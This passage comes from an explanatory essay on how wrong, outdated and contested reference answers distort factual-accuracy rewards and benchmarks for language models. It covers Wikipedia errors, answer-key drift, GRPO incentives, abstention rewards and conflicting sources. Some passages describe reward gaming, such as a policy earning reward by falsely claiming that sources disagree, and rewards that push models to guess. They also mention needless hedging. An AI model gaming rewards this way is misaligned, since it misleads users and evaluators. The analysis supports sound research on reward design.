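| Conflicts over numbers removed | 1,073 | 56.5 |
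| Acceptable ranges added | 1,073 | 58.4 |

The two rounds of source checking removed 145 questions, or 12% of those left after earlier cuts, which is four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. The 12% doesn't apply to SimpleQA as a whole, because in the earlier cuts Haas and colleagues had favored questions that three leading models all got wrong. Questions with a wrong answer key are likely to be among these, since a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Developers who pick difficult questions for training could select faulty ones in the same way.

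Badly written questions are often more common in a test than wrong answers in its key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reviewed samples from fifteen older tests, including tests of mathematics and reading. They inspected every question on which at least one leading model disagreed with the key. In 750 questions from three reading tests, they found 16 wrong answers and 193 questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise badly written. In 200 questions from TabFact, which asks whether claims match Wikipedia tables, they found 3 wrong labels and 27 bad questions. These counts are minimums, because they did not review questions where every model agreed with a mistaken key.

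### Errors in the tests that rank checkers

Developers usually choose a checker by comparing candidates on datasets in which people have judged whether a document supports a statement. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 such datasets. Four language models judged each item, and three further model judges reviewed their reasoning wherever a verdict differed from the human label. The researchers then inspected the remaining 344 items by hand and found that 117 had the wrong label (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). In the other 68, the models were wrong.

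In one ambiguous item, the document calls a football team "United" and the statement calls it the "Red Devils". The document supports the statement only if the reader may use outside knowledge that both names refer to Manchester United. Other items are ambiguous because of rounding or vague wording. The researchers' own first-round judgments matched on only 52.4% of the inspected items.

The roughly 16% of items found faulty is not an estimate of the original datasets' error rate, because Seo and colleagues had already filtered out many unverifiable statements and balanced the labels, and they inspected only items on which models challenged the label. The original annotators had more often missed support for a statement than wrongly found it. After the corrections, the number of items labelled as supported rose from 872 to 897, even after the ambiguous ones were removed, while the number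 labelled as unsupported fell from 869 to 693.

Cleaning the data changed the ranking of the nine checkers. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second to fifth, while OpenAI's much larger o1 rose to second. MiniCheck had ranked ahead of o1 partly because it matched the original labels on the ambiguous items better than any other model, scoring 30.9 against o1's 9.4. Scores on these items are low partly because only items that drew disagreement from strong models were included. Still, a developer choosing between MiniCheck and o1 by the original ranking would have picked the weaker checker, and its mistakes would have gone into the reward along with those of the reference.

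### Thirty claims and one wrong entry

A low error rate per claim can become a high error rate per answer. Suppose that a model writes a biography with 30 claims, all of them true. Suppose also that each claim has an independent 3.3% chance of meeting a wrong entry that leads the checker to report a contradiction. The probability that this happens to at least one claim is

$$1 - 0.967^{30} \approx 0.63$$

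If the reward is the share of claims that pass, the wrong entries lower this biography's score by 3.3% on average. Under the all-or-nothing reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues, the biography gets zero 63% of the time. Their training shortened biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6, and at that length the probability of a zero falls to 37%. Wrong entries therefore give shorter answers an advantage under this reward even when a model never says anything false, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the shortening they caused.

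The 63% is a rough estimate. The confidence interval for Wikipedia's contradictions puts it between 38% and 79%. The calculation also assumes that the wrong statement is always the one the checker retrieves. If that happened only half the time, the probability would be 39%. And Chen, Asai and colleagues used stored web pages, whose error rate nobody has measured.

Independence is the weakest assumption, because errors cluster in particular articles. For a trial with experienced editors, Semnani and colleagues had no trouble assembling ten articles with several confirmed contradictions each. One editor reported seeing 126 flags within a few minutes, though many were probably false alarms, since only about half of CLAIRE's flags held up in the random sample. If $p$ is the error rate of a given article and varies from one article to the next, then

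$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^{30}\big] \;\ge\; \big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^{30}$$

The left side is the share of true biographies that are not checked against any wrong entries. For a given average error rate, clustering the errors can only raise this share. In an extreme case, if all the errors were in a tenth of the articles, 90% of biographies would pass and the other 10% would each be checked against about ten wrong entries.

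Claims within one biography also depend on one another. A wrong birth year in the reference makes the person's age wrong at every later event, so one error can cause several true claims to be marked wrong.

For training, the most important dependence is between answers to the same prompt. When the policy writes eight biographies of Varga, the checker compares all eight with the same article. Every biography that correctly says she left Pécs in 1988 is checked against the same wrong date, and this will keep happening until someone corrects the article. The error is systematic, so sampling more answers doesn't average it out.

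## Outdated entries and Wikipedia drift

An entry that was correct when written can also become wrong. WebQSP, a set of questions with answers from the database Freebase, includes "Who is the president of Peru now?" and gives Ollanta Humala, who held the office from 2011 to 2016. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) distinguish outdated answers like this one from annotation errors, such as WebQSP's answer of "2005" to a question about where Andy Murray started playing tennis.

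The Humala answer is stale, while the Murray answer is an error. To state the difference exactly, let $a^*(q,t)$ be the true answer to question $q$ at time $t$. For an entry $R$ written at time $t_R$, and a user who asks at time $t_U$,

$$\text{error: } R \neq a^*(q,t_R) \qquad\qquad \text{stale: } R = a^*(q,t_R) \neq a^*(q,t_U)$$

"Who was president of Peru in 2014?" can't go stale, because its answer doesn't depend on when someone asks.

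Zhang and colleagues judged only 52 of 100 sampled WebQSP items correct. The other 48 include ambiguous questions and plain errors as well as outdated answers, so 48% is not the rate of outdated answers.

### Changes in the world and changes of editorial mind

Wikipedia drift is the change in articles between a stored snapshot and the live text. Some changes reflect new events, such as an election. In the rest, editors revise what an article says even though the facts haven't changed. The Alan MacMasters hoax ended in 2022, so the dump of 20 December 2021 that *Flame* used would still have credited him with inventing the electric toaster. That claim was false from the start, and a newer snapshot would have corrected it. Other edits introduce errors, so a newer snapshot can also be less accurate on a particular point.

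Some medical cases are harder to classify. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, warn that models memorize medical recommendations that later research changes. "Guidelines recommend this drug" may have been true for years before it went stale. If later trials show that the drug doesn't work, "this drug works" was false all along, although nobody could have known. A new snapshot may correct both statements on the same day, even though only the first was stale.

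### Three dates

The effect of an outdated reference on training depends on when the model's pretraining data ends, when the developer stored the reference, and when the user asks. For example, Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania until January 2023, when Josh Shapiro succeeded him, so a user who asks in 2024 who the governor is should hear "Shapiro". The table shows which answer earns the reward, depending on whether the change of governor came before or after the pretraining data ended and the developer stored the reference.

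| Change of governor | Model's latest information | Reference | Rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before both dates | Shapiro | Shapiro | Shapiro |
| After the reference, before the end of the model's data | Shapiro | Wolf | Wolf |
| After the end of the model's data, before the reference | Wolf | Shapiro | Shapiro |
| After both dates | Wolf | Wolf | Wolf |

A model can easily be newer than its reference. Llama 3.1's pretraining data runs to December 2023, two years past *Flame*'s dump. A developer who trained Llama 3.1 against that dump would reward it for naming Wolf and penalize it for naming Shapiro, pushing a correct model back to the outdated answer. Training against the web pages that Chen and colleagues stored carries the same risk.

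Llama 2 would have the opposite problem with the November 2023 Wikipedia dump that KnowRL used. The reward for "Shapiro" would be correct, but Llama 2's pretraining data ends in September 2022, before the election, so the model could not have learned who won. At best, the data showed that Shapiro was a candidate.

If the governor changes after both dates, the model and the reference agree on Wolf, and training makes the model more confident in an answer that will soon be false. No check during training could have caught this, because Wolf was still governor.

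*LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that models frequently have several partial cutoffs in their data, which correspond to different phases of training. A model could therefore be more up to date than its reference on some subjects and less on others.

### Rewarding facts the model had no way to learn

Suppose Llama 2 writes eight answers to the question about the governor. One names Shapiro, five name Wolf, one gives an invented name and one is "I don't know". A plain right-or-wrong reward gives 1 to the answer naming Shapiro and 0 to the rest. The GRPO formula then gives that answer an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each, so training strongly reinforces the lucky guess and discourages "I don't know" as much as the invented name. If no answer names Shapiro, the model learns nothing from the question.

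This reward encourages guessing because a guess is sometimes rewarded and admitting ignorance never is. *KARL* (2026), which proposes a different reward for abstaining, found that binary rewards improve accuracy but "entirely suppress abstention" and produce high hallucination rates.

Paying the model to abstain changes the incentive. Let $p$ be the probability that a guess is right:

| Reward for the final answer | Expected reward for guessing | Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays more if |
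|---|---|---|---|
| Plain right or wrong | $p$ | 0 | $p > 0$ |
| KnowRL | $3p - 1$ | 1 | $p > 2/3$ |
| Binary reward of Chen and colleagues | $p$ | 1 | never |

As expected from the last row, the model that Chen and colleagues trained guessed less, and its accuracy on the PopQA questions it still attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The reward for abstaining therefore affects guessing more than the age of the reference does. But *KARL* points out that if a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, any reward for abstaining above the reward for a wrong answer gives abstention a positive advantage. This rightly teaches the model to abstain when asked about a governor elected after its data ends, but it also teaches the model to abstain on a fact that it knows and happened not to produce in that group.

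Rewarding a lucky guess can also reinforce false statements in the reasoning behind it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models with GRPO on two sets of knowledge questions. They picked out false statements from reasoning that had ended in a correct, rewarded answer, and used multiple-choice questions to test later versions of each model on them. The models chose these false statements 4.83 percentage points more often after the reward than before. For false statements about questions outside the training set, the rise was 0.17 points. When the correct option was "None of the above", the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, probably because GRPO gives the largest advantages to rare successes. Multiple-choice tests don't measure how often a model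 would produce these falsehoods unprompted, but the probability of generating them also rose.

Reinforcement learning seems to be a poor way to teach new facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models for correct short answers and tested them on facts absent from the training questions. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose by about 15 points. But the untrained models could usually produce the same correct answers if allowed 256 attempts, so training had mostly made existing knowledge easier to retrieve. Accuracy did not improve meaningfully on SimpleQA, where the models were almost never right before training.

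Yang and colleagues recommend training on questions that a model fails in all of 128 attempts. Training on these questions alone, about 18% of their data, produced about 83% of the gain. But choosing questions this way will also collect ones about events after the model's data ends, and ones on which the model is right and the reference is out of date. Atmakuru and Goyal also found the most memorized falsehoods among hard questions.

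Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers instead of rewarding it for its own, provides more direct evidence about new facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) classed questions as known or unknown by whether Google's PaLM 2-S ever answered them correctly before fine-tuning. The model learned the unknown answers slowly, and they did little harm if training stopped early. With longer training, errors on other questions rose in proportion to the number of unknown answers it had learned. On the questions it had answered most reliably before fine-tuning, a model trained only on unknown answers scored 95.6% when training stopped early, but 55.8% once it had learned the whole training set.

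The mix of facts matters as well as their number. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used invented biographies to control which facts a small model had already learned. When every training example of one type of fact, such as people's university subjects, was new to the model, its accuracy on the facts of that type it had already learned fell by more than half. The drop was much smaller when the training set included some familiar facts of the same type. A training set about officials who all took office after the model's data ends would resemble the case where every example was new.

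None of these experiments used reinforcement learning on facts from after a model's cutoff. Together they make it likely that questions about such facts encourage guessing when abstaining earns no reward, but they don't show how large the effect would be.

### How many answers have expired

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how outdated the answer keys of five well-known tests had become. They used a language model to pick out time-sensitive questions, whose factual answers can change. On 18 and 19 July 2025 they searched Wikipedia and the wider web for current answers, and they put the same questions to eight models released between July 2023 and September 2024.

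For time-sensitive question $i$ out of $N$, let $y_i$ be the answer in the key, $y_i^*$ the current answer found by searching, and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer. The dataset drift score is the share of key answers that differ from the current ones:

$$\mathrm{DDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i \neq y_i^*]$$

The evaluation misleading rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the current answer and the key marks it wrong:

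$$\mathrm{EMR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^* \wedge \hat{y}_i \neq y_i]$$

The temporal alignment gap is the model's agreement with the current answers minus its agreement with the key:

$$\mathrm{TAG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\big)$$

| Test | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model |
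|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% |

These figures put the share of time-sensitive answers that had expired between 24% and 64%, but both ends of that range are probably mistakes. The 64% for BoolQ and the 24% for Natural Questions are identical to the shares of questions on which one of the models, Qwen2.5-14B, gave the current answer, and they conflict with the results for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of the BoolQ questions, including 17.1% where that answer didn't match the key. On the other 60.7%, its answer matched both the search results and the key, so at most 39% of the key can have expired. On Natural Questions, its answer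 matched only one of the two about 35% of the time, so at least 35% of the key must differ from the search results. The other three drift scores, from 28% to 37%, fit the rest of the data reasonably well.

Some differences have causes other than an outdated entry. Human reviewers found the retrieved answers about 90% accurate in a sample of 105, and a wrong retrieval will usually look like an outdated answer. The score also counts answers that were wrong from the start. The percentages apply only to time-sensitive questions. Multiplied by the share of such questions in each benchmark, the drift scores come to about 0.8% of all TriviaQA questions and 7% of all TruthfulQA questions.

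Even so, models often lost credit for current answers because the keys were outdated. This happened to GPT-4o-mini on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the test. Across all models and tests, 70% of the alignment gaps were positive, meaning that the model agreed more with the current answers than with the key. Researchers, including Yang and colleagues, also train models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, so outdated answers can affect rewards as well as scores. A model trained and tested on the same old key could improve its score by learning to give the answers that were correct when the key was written.

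Old documents shift models towards old answers. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions that each come with a Wikipedia passage. GPT-4o-mini's alignment gap was +4.4 points without the passages and −14.9 with them. The gap fell for seven of the eight models, and Llama 2's barely changed. Part of this shift comes from models reading the passage correctly, which BoolQ is meant to test. But a checker that reads an old passage equally well will reject a current answer that contradicts it.

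### Former truths and inventions

Of Llama 2's eight answers about Pennsylvania, the five naming Wolf and the one giving an invented name had the same advantage, −0.38. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, later retitled *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, give evidence that these two errors are different kinds of failure. They asked six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and owners of companies. They compared the answers with dated lists of everyone who had held each position, taken from Wikidata in April 2026.

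When a position had changed hands after the model's data ended, the six models named a former holder 850 times and someone who had never held it 2,139 times. Names in the second group may still belong to real people. Llama 2, for example, named Bilić as the coach of the football club NK Lokomotiva, but he isn't on the list of its coaches.

The models were more confident when they named a former holder of a position than when they invented an answer. Elbadry and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible words. Mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for people who had left the position before the model's data ended, and 2.93 for invented answers. A filter that flagged only high-entropy answers missed 55% of these former holders.

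The difference is much clearer in the models' internal activations. Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to tell former holders from invented answers. Given one answer of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly between 89% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. This result covers only small models and four kinds of fact, and training the probe required labelled examples.

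Giving both failures a reward of zero ignores this distinction. "Wolf" shows the model has learned something true about Pennsylvania, and the answer would be correct with a date attached. An invented name suggests the model should have abstained. Penalizing "Wolf" might also weaken an association the model needs when someone asks who was governor in 2020, though Elbadry and colleagues didn't test this.

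If the reference is an outdated 2021 Wikipedia dump, the correct answer "Shapiro" scores zero, the same as an invented name, so a developer who sees only the rewards can't tell whether to replace the reference or teach the model to abstain.

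## Contested claims and the single right answer

By 2024, "Tom Wolf" was an outdated answer to the question of who governs Pennsylvania, and a newer copy of Wikipedia would have fixed it. The year 1986 in Ilse Varga's article is a plain mistake, which an editor would presumably correct after seeing the university's records. But historians of chemistry still disagree about who first synthesized the compound that Varga and her colleague both worked on, so that claim is contested and no newer copy of Wikipedia will settle it.

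Searches often return conflicting information. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a figure that 57% of web queries retrieve contradicting paragraphs, and *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites 25% for unambiguous questions. Both figures probably include conflicts caused by outdated or mistaken pages, so the share of contested questions should be lower.

### Four kinds of dispute

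Experts sometimes disagree about what the evidence shows. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) uses the question "Is aspartame linked to cancer?" The paper's search found a page about an observational study in which heavy consumers of artificial sweeteners had a 13% higher risk of cancer. It also found a page on which industry groups attacked such findings and which noted that regulators still allow the sweetener. Aspartame either causes cancer or it doesn't, but nobody can yet show which, so a reference that answers yes or no may be wrong. A reference can still describe the current state of the evidence accurately.

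In other cases the sources agree on the facts but use different definitions. For example, Wan and colleagues retrieved pages on whether coral snakes are found in Africa. One page counts the Old World species, so its answer is yes, while another describes only the snakes of the southern United States. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, suggest asking whether one person could accept all the answers at once. Someone can consistently believe that King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia is the largest airport by area and that Atlanta's is the busiest by passengers. Each answer is true under its own definition, so an answer key that lists only one omits other correct answers.

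Disputes of political status, such as who owns the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, combine factual questions with a legal one that may not have a straightforward answer. Who administers a territory and who claims it are matters of record. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) lists the claimants for 251 disputed territories and names a controlling country for 161 of them. Who has the right to a territory is a legal question, and the law sometimes supports a firmer answer than "sources differ". In 2014, for example, the UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity, including Crimea, by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. On Taiwan, lawyers disagree about the legal test itself. Some hold that a working government, a territory and a population make a state, and others hold that recognition by other states does.

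Finally, a question can present a value judgment as a fact. MuSiQue, a test that requires several steps of searching, includes a question about who praised "the most influential figure in Islamic philosophy" as a great thinker. The answer key lists George Sarton, who praised Avicenna. But a reader who ranks Mulla Sadra above Avicenna would answer Oliver Leaman, who called Mulla Sadra the most important thinker. Philosophers disagree about whether such rankings can be true. If they can, an encyclopedia is still only weak evidence that a ranking is right, though it is good evidence of who holds it.

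### How references record disagreement

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires editors to represent the significant views in reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Editors should attribute seriously contested assertions to the people who make them and state uncontested facts plainly. Under due weight, a view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of its popularity with editors or the public, so the article on the Earth doesn't give the flat-Earth view equal space.

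Two sides can both appeal to this policy and still disagree about the result, as happened in November 2025 over Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide". Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, objected on the article's discussion page that it stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide. He called the claim highly contested and wanted the opening to say who makes it and mention those who reject it. Editors who defended the wording replied that due weight depends on the best sources, and that genocide scholars and UN investigators counted for more here than governments.

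An article that attributes its contested claims is a better reference than an answer key with one answer per question, but a training pipeline can easily discard the attribution. A program that splits text into atomic claims may turn "some historians credit Varga" into "Varga was first". Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) point out in *WikiContradict* that editors tag Wikipedia articles that contradict themselves or one another, but developers usually strip these warnings when they turn Wikipedia into training data.

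The reference answer can also depend on which language edition of Wikipedia it comes from. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compares tables from nine geography articles in five languages. The death rate on the mountain K2 is 29.5% in the Chinese edition and 26.5% in the Italian. The researchers count the German edition as a third version, at 26.4%, but its 80 deaths in 302 ascents round to 26.5%. Everest's height is 8,849 metres in the English edition and 8,848 in another. The researchers link this difference to the mountain's growth of about 2 millimetres a year, but at that rate it would take five centuries to grow a metre. It is more likely that some editions had not yet copied the new height that China and Nepal announced in 2020.

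Most of these differences come from late updates and small errors, and the study is a small pilot. But it also found that the English articles averaged 94.6 references and the Dutch ones 4.9, so a true claim that passes a check against the English edition may have no support in the Dutch one. The study lists differences in source material and cultural emphasis among the causes, and these would matter more for history or politics than for mountains.

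Answer keys usually have no label for disputed claims. Some designers remove disputed questions. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) dropped any question that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong, treating this as a sign of ambiguity. The *AVeriTeC* dataset (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a rare example that has a label for conflicting evidence. It contains 4,568 real claims that fact-checking organizations had examined, and it adds "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" to the usual labels of supported, refuted and not enough evidence.

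This label covers both real disagreement between sources and true claims that mislead by leaving out context. It applies to 6% to 8% of claims, depending on the part of the dataset. Even with evidence collected by human annotators, the team's own system had an F1 of only 0.15 on this label, compared with 0.74 on refuted claims. The system applied the label whenever one piece of evidence seemed to support a claim and another seemed to refute it, and it often misclassified added context as refutation.

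Training can reward a model for using the conflict label. In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) trained models on AVeriTeC with GRPO, giving a point for choosing the correct verdict from four options. Accuracy reached about 70%, but they don't report results for each label. Only 7.6% of the claims in their evaluation carry the conflict label, so a model could reach 70% without ever using it.

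### What models do with conflicting sources

Models can usually read either side of a conflict correctly and still fail to report the conflict. Hou and colleagues used contradictions tagged by Wikipedia editors to create 253 questions, each with two passages that give different answers. For example, three monks know the recipe for Chartreuse liqueur according to one passage, and two according to the other. A correct response had to give both answers, say that they conflict, and show no preference.

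Human graders scored five models on 48 of the questions. Given one passage at a time, the models answered correctly 83% to 98% of the time. Given both contradictory passages, the best model, Llama 3 70B, scored 10.4% and GPT-4 scored 6.3%. A prompt that warned of contradictions raised Llama's score to 43.8% but GPT-4's only to 10.4%. On conflicts that required some inference, such as subtracting deaths from the number of people aboard a ship, no model exceeded 17.6% even with the warning. The models date from 2024. Many of the contradictions are simple mistakes, so the results measure whether a model detects a conflict more than how it handles a serious dispute.

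Cattan and colleagues at Google directly tested how models handle disputes. They collected 458 queries with real search results and had trained annotators label the kind of conflict, if any, in the results. The right response depends on the kind of conflict. A model should summarize conflicting opinions neutrally, prefer the latest figure when some sources are outdated, and combine compatible answers. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its thinking mode, responded correctly.

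| What the sources contain | Plain prompt | Model first names the kind of conflict | Model is told the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Compatible answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

The model did poorly on conflicting opinions mostly because it failed to recognize them, since its score more than doubled when it first had to name the kind of conflict. Its failed responses typically gave only one view or heavily favored one of several. A language model graded the responses and agreed with human judges on 89% of a sample.

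More recent models still have the problem when they write at length. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting web pages on 100 controversial subjects and asked for three-paragraph reports. In the average report, 51% to 54% of the claims had at least one page supporting them and at least one contradicting them. When the instructions told the models in detail to hedge and attribute claims, the range was 50% to 56%.

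When a model takes a side, it may do so for poor reasons. Wan and colleagues showed models two passages with opposite answers and required a yes or a no. Models were more likely to side with a passage when a line at the top stated that the text was about the question, but not when scientific references were added. The tests used models from 2023 and allowed no nuanced answers, but a checker with the same bias would favour whichever page most resembled the claim.

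A model's answer to a contested question can also depend on the language of the question. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), GPT-4o without search assigned the Spratly Islands to Vietnam when asked in English, Malay, Tagalog or Vietnamese, and to China when asked in Chinese.

### When the key lists one of two answers

Suppose a question asks who first synthesized Varga's compound, and the answer key names her colleague. Of eight answers a model writes, four name Varga, three name the colleague, and one states that historians disagree. A reward for matching the key gives the three answers naming the colleague an advantage of 1.29 each and the other five an advantage of −0.77 each. Training therefore discourages accurately reporting the dispute as much as it discourages naming Varga, and repeated updates tend to concentrate the model's answers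 on one name.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, measured how often training questions have a supported answer that differs from the key. They had five search models answer 49,938 questions 16 times each. Four other models then judged whether the search results supported each differing answer, and the researchers kept those that at least three judged to be supported. People agreed with 96% of a sample of these decisions. The researchers found another supported answer for 19.0% of the questions overall and for 27.6% of those from MuSiQue.

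Most of the published examples involve differences in wording, not real disputes. In one, the answer key lists Constantinople as the place where an Ottoman sultan died, and the alternative answer is the palace in Constantinople where he died. A reward that requires a word-for-word match with the key penalizes an answer that is only worded differently in the same way as one that takes another side in a real dispute.

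The team's remedy was to add the alternatives to the key and reward answers by F1. Precision is the share of the model's answers that appear in the key, recall is the share of the key's answers that the model gives, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \qquad\qquad r = 1 - 0.4\,(1 - F_1)$$

A well-formed response with no correct answer gets 0.1. Applied to Varga's compound, the rule gives these rewards:

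| Model's response | Key lists only the colleague | Key lists both |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Varga | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Both names | 0.87 | 1.00 |

A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.4 on four tests, compared with 44.4 for one trained on the same questions with the original answer keys. The tests' keys still listed one answer per question, and the score penalizes extra answers, so the gain probably doesn't come only from giving more answers.

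Yet a list of names doesn't show the reader that they are competing answers. "Varga and her colleague" could mean they made the compound together, which neither group of historians believes. A response that merges two contradictory answers in this way is wrong under the grading rules of Hou and colleagues.

### Bare answers, attributions and reports of disagreement

A model can word its answer about the compound in several ways. Suppose the reference contains one historian's passage crediting Varga and another's crediting the colleague, and the key names the colleague. The rewards then depend on the type of check:

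| Answer | Matches the key | Some source supports it | No source contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Varga was first" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Her colleague was first" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "One historian credits Varga" | 0 | 1 | 1 if the checker keeps the attribution, otherwise 0 |
| "Historians disagree about who was first" | 0 | 1 if the checker combines the passages, otherwise 0 | 1 |

Checking only whether a claim has support is too lenient on answers that state one side of a dispute without mentioning the other. Liu and colleagues show a response that would get a perfect FActScore because at least one document supports each of its six claims, even though documents in the same collection contradict four of them. An all-or-nothing check for contradictions is too strict, because it can penalize a response for stating either side. The safest options for a model trained with that reward are to attribute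 the claim, report the disagreement or leave the subject out.

An attributed claim such as "One historian credits Varga" is correct if the historian wrote that, just as a summary is correct if it matches the document. This makes the claim easy to check, but the model still chooses whom to cite, and a reader may take the citation as an endorsement. When researchers asked GPT-4o for citations on the Spratly Islands, one answer accurately reported that China "asserts" that much of the territory is its own but left out the other claimants.

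Attributed sentences can also cause errors in a metric designed to detect one-sidedness. Liu and colleagues suspect that their detailed instructions failed partly because models wrote "A reports X" and "B reports Y" as separate claims. Each sentence presents only one side, so it counts against the report even if the report as a whole is balanced.

Saying that sources differ is useful only when they do. If a reward always accepted that answer, the policy could earn it by claiming disagreement about settled facts, such as the boiling point of water. Models sometimes lean this way already. Cattan and colleagues found that Gemini's errors on questions without a conflict were often needless hedges. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) offers a partial solution, which rewards a model for covering all the valid answers when a question has several and for precision when it has one.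 But someone must first decide which questions have several, and even the best model in Cattan and colleagues' study identified the kind of conflict correctly only 65.3% of the time.

A model can also report both sides and then say which is right, as *Don't Pick a Winner* recommends. The paper treats the choice as a bet that depends on how often each source has been right. Fixed rules did worse. On questions a model could answer unaided, a method called AdaCAD repeated a wrong document's error 70% of the time, compared with 20% for a model that simply read the document.

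Committing to a single answer makes sense when one source is mistaken, and can make sense when experts clearly lean one way. When a dispute is over definitions, a better answer specifies which definition it uses. For a territorial dispute, the model can state who governs the territory and who claims it. A model's record of factual accuracy gives it little basis for picking a side on a question of value.

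Models need to judge sources rather than just count them. When Liu and colleagues told models which of their claims the retrieved documents contradicted and let them try again, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 1 to 4 points. But one model that had correctly answered that Singapore bans the sale and import of chewing gum, but not chewing it, switched to the wrong answer because several authoritative-looking pages said that chewing was illegal.

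### Who chooses the reference

On some subjects, the choice of reference determines whether a claim is marked correct. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million articles from state media. With the country labels removed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared what Russian and Ukrainian outlets report about Crimea. The Russian articles present a referendum with 96–97% support for "reunification", while the Ukrainian ones describe a "puppet government". A checker could use either set of articles as its reference, apply it without error, and reject what the other set reports.

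Critics dispute the common view that Wikipedia is neutral. Larry Sanger, who co-founded the site, argued in *Wikipedia Is Badly Biased* (2020) that it had abandoned neutrality and stated left-leaning positions as fact. In 2025 he proposed allowing competing articles on the same subject and abolishing the lists of sources that editors treat as unreliable. In a 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, David Rozado found that articles tended to mention right-leaning public figures with somewhat more negative sentiment than left-leaning ones. This measure can't distinguish slant from accurate accounts of unfavourable events.

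Wikipedia's defenders reply that editors rate sources on their record of accuracy and argue in public, and that anyone can inspect and challenge the result. Research by the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu partly supports each side. They found that early articles on US politics leaned Democratic and that the average moved towards neutrality as the encyclopedia grew, mainly because new articles leaned the other way rather than because editors rebalanced old ones.

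Elon Musk proposed replacing the reference. In June 2025 Grok, the model made by his company xAI, generated a reply stating that right-wing political violence in the United States had recently been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. Musk called this false and accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". Days later he announced that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result. He argued that models learn from far too much uncorrected garbage. The AI researcher Gary Marcus compared the plan to George Orwell's *1984* and accused Musk of rewriting history to match his own beliefs.

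Musk is right that the existing corpus contains many errors, as the contradictions within Wikipedia show. Deleting an error such as Varga's 1986 requires only better records, but for a contested claim somebody has to decide which side to delete, and the retrained model would have no trace of that side.

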